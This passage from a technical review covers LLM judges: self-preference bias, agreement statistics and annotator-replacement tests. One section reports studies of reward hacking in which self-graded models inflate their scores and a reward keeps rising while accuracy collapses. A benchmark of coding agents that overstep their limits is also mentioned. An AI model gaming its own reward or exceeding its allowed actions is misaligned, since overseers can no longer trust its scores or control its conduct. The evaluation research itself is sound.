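A model might also defend its answer when someone offers a correction. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with instructions that a program can check, such as including a certain word or avoiding commas. They collected 85 drafts that broke an instruction and paired each with an edit that the program confirmed as a fix. In the original conversation, the model that wrote the draft chose whether to accept the edit. A model from another family made this choice in a new conversation.

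The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the edits, and fresh models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so this test gave no evidence that models defend their own drafts.

Guey and Bougault acknowledge an important weakness in the comparison. The four author models had similar rejection rates, from 13.7% to 17.5%, but the fresh models' rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%, depending on whose drafts they saw. A strict fresh model could therefore hide an author model's reluctance to reject. The test also covered only mid-tier models and simple instructions.

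The test also doesn't measure whether a model can recognize a bad correction, because every edit was a valid fix and a model that accepted them all would have looked perfect. Not every rejection was a mistake, though. One author objected that an edit added the required name to a limerick but broke its rhyme scheme, and the program didn't check rhyme.

These results don't contradict Tsui's. A proposed edit comes from the user and shows where the problem is, so the model doesn't have to find the error in its own text.

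### Training on self-assigned scores

A system that trains on its own scores can learn to exploit any error in them. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had models write an answer and grade it from 0 to 1, then used the grade as the reward, so a grade of 1 earned the maximum reward whatever the answer was. When Llama-3.1-8B learned to summarize news this way, its reward rose to about 0.95, but its summaries scored only about 0.05 for word overlap with a reference. When that overlap was the reward instead, its summaries scored about 0.20.

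The model's grades exceeded the overlap scores by 0.92 when the grades set the reward, and by about 0.55 when the model still wrote grades but training ignored them. Overconfidence accounts for only part of the 0.55, because a good summary can use different words from the reference. The 0.37 difference between the two gaps is better evidence of the reward's effect. Africa and Ting found much less inflation when the model classified film reviews, where the right answer is clear.

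Other systems avoid explicit grades and reward a model for being confident or for giving its own most common answer. This can work for a while. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such methods, describes a run in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Even when the majority answer was wrong, most wrong answers differed from it and so correctly earned no reward.

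*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy rose and then fell with every such method tested. The training strengthens whatever the model already prefers, which helps if its confident answers are mostly right and hurts if they are mostly wrong. Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains how the damage spreads between problems. A change that pushes all answers the same way, such as toward a favorite number, earns reward on every problem at once. In extreme cases, the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) also looks for errors shared across a batch of problems, since unrelated errors can partly cancel out.

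Outside checks can prevent this collapse. In one study that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, providing correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented it when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they picked them at random. In another, requiring a computer-checked proof of the majority answer worked about as well as using the true answers. In one run, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward kept rising, so anyone who trains this way needs a separate set of questions with known answers to see whether the model is still improving.

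## Testing whether a model favours its own outputs

A judge that votes for its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because those answers may be better. If a model solves 90% of mathematics problems and its competitor solves 50%, a fair judge will mostly prefer the first model's solutions, even if the first model is the judge. A test for self-preference therefore has to separate deserved votes from undeserved ones.

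### Unearned credit and unrecognized merit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate these votes with a short formula. The judge compares its own answer with another model's answer to the same question, and an outside standard, such as an answer key, determines which is better. The bias is the share of the vote that the judge gives itself minus the share of comparisons it deserves to win. This equals:

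bias = (1 − W) × U − W × (1 − R)

W is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. U is the share of the vote that the judge gives its own answer when that answer is worse, and R is the share it gives when that answer is better. The first part of the formula measures the credit the judge wrongly gives its own answers, and the second measures the credit it wrongly withholds from them.

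Suppose a judge's answers are better in 60% of comparisons. It votes for its own answer 90% of the time when that answer is better and 50% of the time when it is worse. Its unearned credit is 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 and its unrecognized merit is 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06, so its bias is 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14, or 14 percentage points. Counting the votes gives the same result, because the judge votes for itself 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 74% of the time, but its answers are better only 60% of the time.

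The two parts can cancel out. A judge with W = 0.80, U = 0.40 and R = 0.90 has a bias of zero, even though it gives itself 40% of the vote when its answer is worse. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on U.

But a high U doesn't prove favoritism either. A judge that flips a coin picks its own answers half the time. If those answers deserve to win only 30% of the time, the formula gives a bias of 20 points, although the coin has no preference. Real models can produce a similar error because they tend to judge badly on questions they can't answer, which are also the questions where their own answers lose.

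### Another model's wrong answer as a control

To find out how much of U is ordinary error, Roytburg and colleagues replace the judge's losing answer with a losing answer from another model and ask the judge to vote again. Any extra votes the judge gives its own losing answer are evidence of self-preference. On competition mathematics, for example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong solutions 54.1% of the vote and other models' wrong solutions 34.1%, a difference of 20.0 points. This result rests on only 20 problems because a strong model gets few wrong.

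The control can reverse a conclusion about which judges are biased. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared judges' verdicts with the combined verdict of three other models. Qwen2.5-0.5B gave its own answers a win rate 41.7 points higher than the three models did, while for Qwen2.5-14B the difference was only 2.1 points. They concluded that larger judges are less biased. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the answers and verdicts that Chen and colleagues had released:

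| Judge | Vote for its own losing answers | Vote for other models' losing answers | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge gives half its vote to a losing answer no matter who wrote it, which is about what random guessing would give. The 32B judge makes far fewer mistakes, but it gives its own losing answers twice as much of the vote as it gives other models' losing answers. Its errors are therefore more likely than the smallest judge's to change a ranking that includes the judge itself.

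### How much survived

Roytburg and colleagues report results for 54 combinations of judge and dataset. In 28 of them (52%), the judge still showed a statistically significant preference for its own answers after the control. In the results table, the average relative drop from U to the excess is 89.6% across the 50 combinations that don't involve news summaries. Only about a tenth remained, as the paper's conclusion also states. The introduction likewise attributes the 89.6% to the judges' uncertainty. But the abstract gives the share of significant results as 51% and says that it covers 89.6% of self-preference, which sounds as if most of the effect survived.

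A simpler measure from the same table is the share of the vote that judges gave to losing answers. Across those 50 combinations, it averaged 38.8% for the judges' own losing answers and 34.0% for other models', an excess of 4.8 points. The excess varied widely. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, it was 23.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B and −12.6 for Llama-3.2-3B.

The control works only if the two losing answers are about equally bad. If the other model's answer is more obviously wrong, the judge will reject it more often, and this will look like self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only wrong answers that matched the judge's own, and then only answers from models of similar ability. Both checks gave results consistent with the main ones, though less precise.

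The control also changes how to read the early evidence. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) linked self-preference in news summarization to a model's ability to recognize its own text. The forum post *Manipulating self-preference in LLMs* describes judges favoring their own summaries even where people saw no difference in quality. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the judges gave their own losing summaries 47% to 50% of the vote, and other models' losing summaries 18 to 23 points more. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries should lose, so this reversal depends on the verdicts of a model from the same family.

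### Self-preference on objective criteria

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether judges favour their own outputs when they score with a rubric. A rubric might seem to leave less room for favouritism than a comparison, especially if each criterion has a definite answer. The study used 12 judges and two benchmarks that a program can mark: IFEval, which contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, which contains programming problems with tests that the code must pass. The judges decided whether each answer met each criterion.

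Pombal and colleagues measured how often a judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. They divided this error rate for the judge's own answers by its average error rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge wrongly passes its own failures twice as often as those of unrelated models. The table shows six of the judges. The third column of figures gives the same ratio for answers from other models in the judge's family.

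| Judge | IFEval, own answers | LiveCodeBench, own answers | LiveCodeBench, siblings' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 11.91 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 8.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 1.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.18 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On LiveCodeBench, most judges clearly favoured their own code.

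GPT-5's verdicts on this benchmark were 97% accurate overall. Its ratio of 20 doesn't mean that most of its verdicts on its own code were wrong, because a judge that wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures would have the same ratio. The ratio can also rise while a judge makes fewer errors, if its errors fall faster on other models' answers than on its own.

Strong models may also make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find harder to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped answers by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the groups and to zero in the easiest one. In the hardest group, GPT-OSS-120B's ratio was 1.13, which could be due to chance. Difficulty therefore explains only part of the effect.

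Repeated errors could explain some of the rest, since the gap in knowledge that made the model write a bug can also make it miss the bug when scoring. This makes the score too high even if the model doesn't recognize or favour its own work.

### Up to 11 points on a medical benchmark

Many criteria in HealthBench, the medical benchmark described earlier, are matters of judgment, so there is no answer key. Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large judges as the reference. They calculated how far each judge's score for each model differed from this reference, then subtracted the judge's average difference to remove general leniency or harshness.

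Seven of the 12 judges raised their own scores and five lowered them, mostly by less than two points out of 100. Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by 10.9 points and GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6. The effect on a comparison can be larger than on one score. Gemma 3 4B also lowered GPT-5's score by 12.5 points, so it moved the gap between the two models by 23.4 points.

Self-preference probably accounts for only part of Gemma's 10.9 points. Six other judges, including Llama and Qwen models, also raised Gemma 3 4B's score, by 3 to 5 points. Something in its answers seems to raise its score with many judges but not in the majority vote.

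Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy. It was also stronger on negative criteria, which deduct points for faults.

### Answers of equal quality

Another way to remove the effect of quality is to compare only answers that are equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 everyday questions. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Three human experts grouped the answers by quality, and their groupings agreed with this rule on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult set of pairs.

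Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that contained its own answer, in both orders. Yang and colleagues measured how often each model chose its own answer both times, and subtracted a baseline, the rate at which it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a difference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, so it favored other models by 22.9 points.

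Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed almost no difference. But some models could barely tell which answer was better. When one answer was at least 2.5 points better than the other, Llama-3.2-3B picked the better one only 51% of the time, so its near-zero bias isn't evidence that it judges fairly. Of the thirteen models that picked the better answer at least 80% of the time, six favored their own answers by more than 8 points, four favored others' by more than 8 points, and three were in between.

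A result for one model doesn't carry over to its next version. DeepSeek-V3.2 favored its own answers by 22.6 points, but the earlier DeepSeek-V3-0324 did so by only 2.4.

Subtracting the baseline can't completely remove a judge's general preferences about style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. The baseline counts each pair of other models' answers from both sides, so a style that helps one answer hurts the other by the same amount. These effects cancel, leaving half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. The baseline therefore corrects for sensitivity to order. If most judges preferred LongCat's style but the two models that set the quality scores did not, LongCat would still seem to favor itself. To rule this out, an evaluator has to check whether other judges favor LongCat's answers just as much.

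### A shared taste for model-written text

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, runs this check on data from a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues. Five models each wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models then chose between each description and one written by a person. Because every model judged every model's text, the results form a square table, with each model's verdicts on its own text along the diagonal.

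The following invented example has only two models. Each cell shows how often the judge chose the model's text over the human one.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Text by A | 80% | 76% |
| Text by B | 64% | 60% |

Judges A and B both choose A's text 16 points more often than B's, so judge A's gap is not evidence of self-preference. Judge A also chooses model-written text slightly more often than judge B does, whichever model wrote it. On average, the judges choose their own text 70% of the time and each other's text 70% of the time, so the own-model premium is zero.

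In the real data, the premium for a model's own text was 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The model that wrote a text preferred it more strongly than any other judge did in only 4 of 15 cases. The models' general preference for model-written text was far larger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time.

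Żatuchin estimates that the test had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, but it could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. The five models all date from 2024 or earlier, and they chose between human and model text, not between two models' answers. Żatuchin also discloses running a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and whether models have the same preferences matters to that business.

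Whether a model favours its own work or model-written work in general matters when it has to compare its work with a person's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the tasks include graphic design and planning research projects. On work like this, a colleague's draft will sometimes be better than the model's. If the model still chose its own draft, it might have either preference. To find out which, someone would have to show it another model's output beside the human work.

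### Why a judge might favor its own text

Judges may favour their own outputs because they recognize them. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own answers that it claimed and 0.72 for those it didn't claim. This fits the link between self-recognition and self-preference that Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported, but it doesn't show which causes the other, since a judge may be more likely to claim an answer it already considers good. Żatuchin cites two studies that found no consistent ability among models to recognize their own text.

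A judge could also favour its own outputs because they are familiar, without recognising them as its own. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and it is usually low for the model's own text. Wataoka and colleagues found in 2024 that judges gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared answers with similar perplexity. Among the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench but only 1.03 on HealthBench. Familiarity can't account for the preference in code, but it may account for much of the preference in medical answers.

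A judge may also prefer an answer because it would have given the same one. A reader commenting on *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* pointed out that a judge has to work out its own answer before it can check another, and two runs of one model tend to give the same answer. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes research in which judges favored models that make errors similar to their own. But shared answers can't fully explain self-preference, because it persisted when Roytburg and colleagues compared a judge's wrong answers only with identical wrong answers from other models.

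Telling a judge that it wrote a text can also shift its scores. In an experiment by Chae and colleagues that Żatuchin summarizes, controlling for quality and harshness removed most of the judges' apparent self-preference, but the word "self" still shifted their scores. A label can't explain the results on LiveCodeBench or HealthBench because those judges saw no author names.

Models from one family share much of their training, so they may share a style, knowledge and errors. On LiveCodeBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was almost as high for other models in its family as for itself, and GPT-OSS-120B's was higher for other models in its family than for itself. *Who Judges Matters* found that judges favored their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Philipp and colleagues found differences of 6.6 and 11.5 points within the GPT and Gemma families on clinical questions.

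Training data can produce a similar effect across families. Chen and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations. The resulting models favored themselves by 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 points for the chat versions the companies had trained separately.

The family results suggest that much of what evaluators call self-preference comes from style, shared errors and familiarity, rather than from a judge identifying itself as the author. For someone who only wants a fair ranking, the cause matters mainly because it determines which remedies can work.

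### What the remedies remove

The table shows how much self-preference remained after each of three remedies. The measures differ, so the rows show which remedies had an effect but not which worked best.

| Remedy | Judge or author | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five judges | GPT-5 | Ratio on LiveCodeBench | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Majority vote of five judges | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ratio on LiveCodeBench | 1.78 | 1.29 |
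| Majority vote of five judges | GPT-5 | Ratio on IFEval | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Rewriting both answers in an "attractive" style | Llama-3.1-8B | Excess win rate, in points | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Rewriting both answers in a humorous style | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Excess win rate, in points | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Judging five qualities separately | LongCat-Flash-Chat | Preference for own answer, in points | 30.7 | 9.2 |

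The panel in Pombal and colleagues' test had one judge from each of five model families, including the model that wrote the answer. The panel significantly reduced the ratio for four of the five models on LiveCodeBench. On IFEval, the changes for individual judges could all be due to chance. A majority vote helps because the vote of the model that wrote the answer decides the result only when the other four judges are evenly split. It can't correct an error that most of the judges make, and the five judges often passed the same failures.

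Averaging scores from a panel of judges leaves a small, predictable bias. If each of five judges adds 5 points to its own model's score, each of those models gains 1 point in the average. Their order relative to each other stays the same, but a model with no judge on the panel falls 1 point behind them. The evaluator can avoid this by leaving out each judge's scores for models in its own family. The judges' scores then cover different sets of models, so the evaluator also has to correct for how harshly each judge scores.

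A single judge from an unrelated family removes self-preference and family preference, because it never scores its own family's answers. Its scores can still be biased. On HealthBench, Qwen3-4B raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by 7.1 points and lowered GPT-5's by 7.4, although it is related to neither. These shifts are larger than most judges' bias toward themselves. An outside judge also keeps any preference for model-written text that it shares with other models, so using one doesn't solve the problem when the evaluation compares models with people.

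Removing the authors' names is easy and prevents the label effect, but the experiments in this section found self-preference even when no names were shown. Hiding an author's style takes more work. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style, which reduced the excess win rate by 30% to 62% in the four cases they report in detail. Rewriting can introduce errors or hide existing ones, and it is unsuitable if style is part of what the evaluator wants to measure.

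Asking for separate verdicts has fewer side effects. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), and the answer that won the most criteria won overall. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% in the four strongly biased judges they tested. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was less than 20%. The judges remained about as good at recognizing clearly better answers.

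More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. Asking the same four judges to explain themselves before the verdict sometimes slightly increased it. Roytburg and colleagues, using their control, also found mixed effects, including increases for Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 more reasoning effort on IFEval, which made the models' verdicts slightly more accurate but didn't lower their ratios.

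An evaluator who has to use a judge related to one of the candidates can measure the judge's bias directly. The evaluator collects questions with known answers that the related candidate and at least one unrelated candidate both got wrong, then shows the judge each wrong answer beside a correct one, without names and in both orders. How much more often the judge votes for the related candidate's wrong answers than for the unrelated candidate's estimates the bias. If that difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 40 points, 100 questions give a standard error of 4 points, which is small enough to detect a bias like the 20 points found for Qwen2.5-72B, but not the average bias of about 5 points.

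## Measuring agreement with human raters and correcting for disagreement

A judge can treat every model equally and still give scores that people wouldn't. To check for this, the evaluator has people rate a sample of the same texts and compares their scores with the judge's. No measure of agreement detects every kind of error, so a judge can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

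Suppose a judge and a person each pass or fail the same 100 answers:

| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the person give the same verdict, which is 85% here. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would also score 85%, because the person passed 85% of them.

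Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance, which is what the two raters would reach if each kept the same pass rate but chose the answers at random. Both would pass 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the answers and both would fail 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, so chance agreement is 78%. The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This gives (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The judge that passes everything gets 0. The real judge does only a little better because, as the table shows, it caught just 5 of the 15 answers that the person failed.

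If the judge and the person had each passed half the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Kappas from datasets with very different pass rates are therefore hard to compare.

Kappa can fall below zero when one label is rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, compared judges with human annotators on several types of violation. Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 on one type, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two types that hardly ever occurred. The paper attributes the negative values to this rarity, since chance agreement is then close to 100% and a few disagreements can push kappa below zero.

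A judge can agree with a human rater on most answers and still miss every violation. If a person flags 2 answers out of 100 and the judge flags 2 different ones, they agree on 96% of the answers and kappa is −0.02, but the judge has missed both violations the person found. Two violations are too few to measure how well the judge catches them, so the evaluator needs a sample with more. Kappa also changes with the proportion of violations in the sample, so it is clearer to report the share of violations the judge caught and the share of clean answers it passed.

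*Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) also reports two alternatives that are less sensitive to rare labels, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. For the table above, PABAK is 0.70 and AC1 is 0.81. But the judge that passes everything gets 0.70 and 0.83, so you couldn't detect it with either measure. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside chance-corrected measures, which is safer than relying on either alone. Publishing the four counts is better still, because readers can then calculate any measure they like.

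### Agreement on a rating scale

Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between scores of 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa counts larger differences more heavily. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance. With linear weights, a four-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference, and with quadratic weights it counts 16 times as much.

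Krippendorff's alpha has the same basic form, but it works with any number of raters and doesn't need every rater to score every item. It can treat scores as unordered labels, as ranks or as numbers. For two raters and unordered labels, it nearly equals kappa. For the pass-or-fail table, it is also 0.32.

Pearson correlation is high when the judge's scores, plotted against the human scores, lie close to a rising straight line. Spearman correlation uses only the order of the scores. Neither changes if the judge adds the same amount to every score, so both can be high even when the judge's scores differ from the human ones.

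Suppose a person gives 25 answers each of the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge scores every answer exactly one point higher:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Agreement within one point | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, scores as numbers | 0.67 |
| Pearson and Spearman correlation | 1.00 |

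All of these figures are correct. If the evaluator only wants to rank answers, this judge is perfect, because it puts them in the same order as the person did. If answers need a 4 to pass, it passes every answer that the person gave a 3. The quadratic kappa of 0.71 is in the range researchers often call "substantial agreement", although the judge never gave the same score as the person. An evaluator should therefore also report the average difference between the judge's scores and the person's, which is +1.0 here.

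Correlation and kappa also depend on the sample. A judge that easily separates terrible answers from excellent ones will have a high correlation on a mixed set and a much lower one on a set of good answers. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which tests the extraction of legal reasoning, two sets of ratings matched exactly on 78.6% of items and never differed by more than a point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11. A single rating accounted for most of the items, so there was little variation on which the two sets could agree.

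The following table summarizes the measures:

| Measure | What raises it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Identical verdicts | A judge that always gives the common verdict |
| Cohen's kappa | Identical verdicts beyond chance | The size of each disagreement |
| Weighted kappa | Scores that are close together | A small, constant shift, especially with quadratic weights |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Low disagreement among all raters | Which rater is the odd one out |
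| Pearson correlation | Scores along a straight line | Harshness, leniency and a stretched scale |
| Spearman correlation | The same order | The same errors, and uneven gaps between scores |

### High agreement doesn't make raw scores safe

Researchers often report a high kappa and then compare systems using the judge's scores alone. Arawjo (2026) simulated this practice in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, using biased judges and systems that were equally good. On rating scales, the risk of finding a false difference was highest when quadratic weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to normal only above 0.99. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a higher kappa lowered the risk, but one simulated judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced a false difference about 37% of the time.

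A small bias is easier to detect when a judge has little random noise. Suppose a judge gives one system an extra 0.2 points for longer answers. That 0.2 disappears in the noise if the judge's scores are otherwise erratic, but becomes statistically significant if they are otherwise excellent. These results come from simulations with biases built in, so they show what can happen, not how often it does.

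### Human-human agreement as the yardstick

A kappa of 0.5 could be poor for checking dates but as good as anyone can expect for judging humor. For open-ended text, human judgment defines the right answer, and people disagree. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALTRA-TEST* that even a human rater wouldn't match the majority vote perfectly, so a model judge's score is hard to interpret until we know how well people do on the same items.

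The judge's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other have to be measured the same way. Suppose three people each choose the right one of two labels 80% of the time and make their errors independently. Any two of them agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. Their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, so a judge that is also right 80% of the time, with independent errors, agrees with it on 74%. The judge's figure is six points higher even though it is only as accurate as each person. Comparing each person with a majority that includes their own vote makes the judge look worse than people instead, because it raises the human figure to 84%.

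Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, checked each of their judging tasks on 135 items against the majority vote of five experts. The kappas were 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84, each within the range of kappas between pairs of experts. This comparison slightly favors the model judges, because a majority vote of five experts is steadier than one expert's opinion.

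Agreement with human raters is also a poor measure of a judge when the raters disagree for good reasons. A doctor may fail a medical answer for leaving out a rare danger, while a patient passes it because it is clear. Averaging their ratings produces a target that represents neither view, and a judge can score well by matching whichever group is larger. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that followed the larger of two groups usually passed their test, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated.

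People can also agree and be wrong. If the raters and the judge all give high scores to confident but false answers, agreement will be high, and more ratings from similar people won't reveal the problem. Only outside evidence, such as a reference answer or a program's test results, can reveal it.

### The alternative annotator test

Even with a human figure for comparison, someone has to decide how close to it the model must come. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a procedure that gives a yes-or-no result and needs at least three human raters and a random sample of about 50 to 100 items.

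1. Have the people and the judge label the sample.
2. Set one person aside. For each item, calculate how well the judge matches the remaining people, and how well the excluded person matches them. For labels, this is the share of the others who chose the same label. For numerical scores, it is based on the distance from the others' scores.
3. Find the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the excluded person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count toward both.
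4. Subtract a margin from the person's share, because human work costs more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the reduced share. If so, the judge beats this person.
6. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

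Suppose Ann, Ben and the judge pass one answer that Carla fails. With Carla set aside, the judge matches both remaining raters and Carla matches neither, so the judge did better than Carla. With Ann set aside, the judge and Ann tie because each matches Ben but not Carla.

Suppose that over 100 items the judge does better than Carla on 10, Carla does better on 15, and they tie on 75. The judge's share is 85% and Carla's is 90%. With the expert margin of 0.2, the judge's share has to be above 70%, and the evidence that it is is strong (*t* = −3.0). With the crowd-worker margin of 0.1, it has to be above 80%, and the evidence is too weak (*t* = −1.0). A judge that did slightly worse than Carla can therefore replace her if she is an expert but not if she is a crowd worker. The margin is larger for experts because their time costs more, but in a medical or legal evaluation experts may call for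 the smaller margin.

To compare judges, Calderon and colleagues average each judge's shares from step 3 over all the people. This average usually ranks judges in the same order as accuracy or correlation, but it did not on the SummEval summaries. There, Mistral-7B had a higher average share than GPT-4o (0.62 versus 0.48) but a lower correlation with human ratings (0.12 versus 0.54). Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to how unevenly the human ratings were spread, and they offer an adjustment for such data.

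A pass applies only to the task, the instructions and the kind of people in the sample. Judges often passed for some qualities in a dataset and failed for others, so testing each quality separately is more informative than testing only the total score.

### What AltRA-Test changes

The original test requires each person to label enough items for a comparison. But in crowd work, hundreds of people may label a few items each, and many datasets don't record who gave which label. Omar and colleagues found that 11 of their 20 datasets didn't meet the requirements of the existing tests. Their AltRA-Test, from November 2026, requires at least three human labels per item but no record of who gave them.

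1. Draw a random sample of the items, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each item, draw three human labels at random.
3. Make a copy of this panel and replace one human label per item with the judge's.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel and the mixed panel.
5. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha and add a margin, which by default is 10% of the human disagreement (1 minus the human alpha).
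6. Repeat all this a few hundred times. The judge passes if at least about 95% of the results are above zero.

If the human raters' alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.1 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above about 0.56. If the human raters' alpha is 0.90, the margin shrinks to 0.01. The original test uses the same margin however well people agree.

The 10% limit applies to the whole panel. Two of the three pairs in a mixed panel include the judge, so the judge can disagree with people roughly 15% more than people disagree with each other before the panel exceeds the limit.

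Omar and colleagues compared the tests in simulations with known labels. With 200 items, AltRA-Test accepted 98% of the judges that were more accurate than the people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the better judges. At any given rate of wrong acceptances, it accepted more good judges than the older tests. Three of the six authors also designed the original test, and the simulated errors were simpler than real ones. However, one real dataset, made up of images with known labels, supports the result. On that dataset, AltRA-Test accepted 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

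The test is uninformative when people barely agree, because the margin is then wide and replacing one near-random label with another changes little. A judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Below that, the evaluator should first improve the instructions or ask whether the question has a shared answer.

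They suggest running the test separately within each group of raters for tasks where people differ for good reasons. They also offer a stricter version that fails a judge for making the panel agree too much, because such a judge would hide real differences of opinion.

### Unreadable verdicts can raise agreement

Extracting the wrong score from a verdict usually lowers agreement with human raters, but dropping unreadable verdicts can raise it. Judge models may write their vaguest verdicts about borderline answers, where their scores are also most likely to differ from people's.

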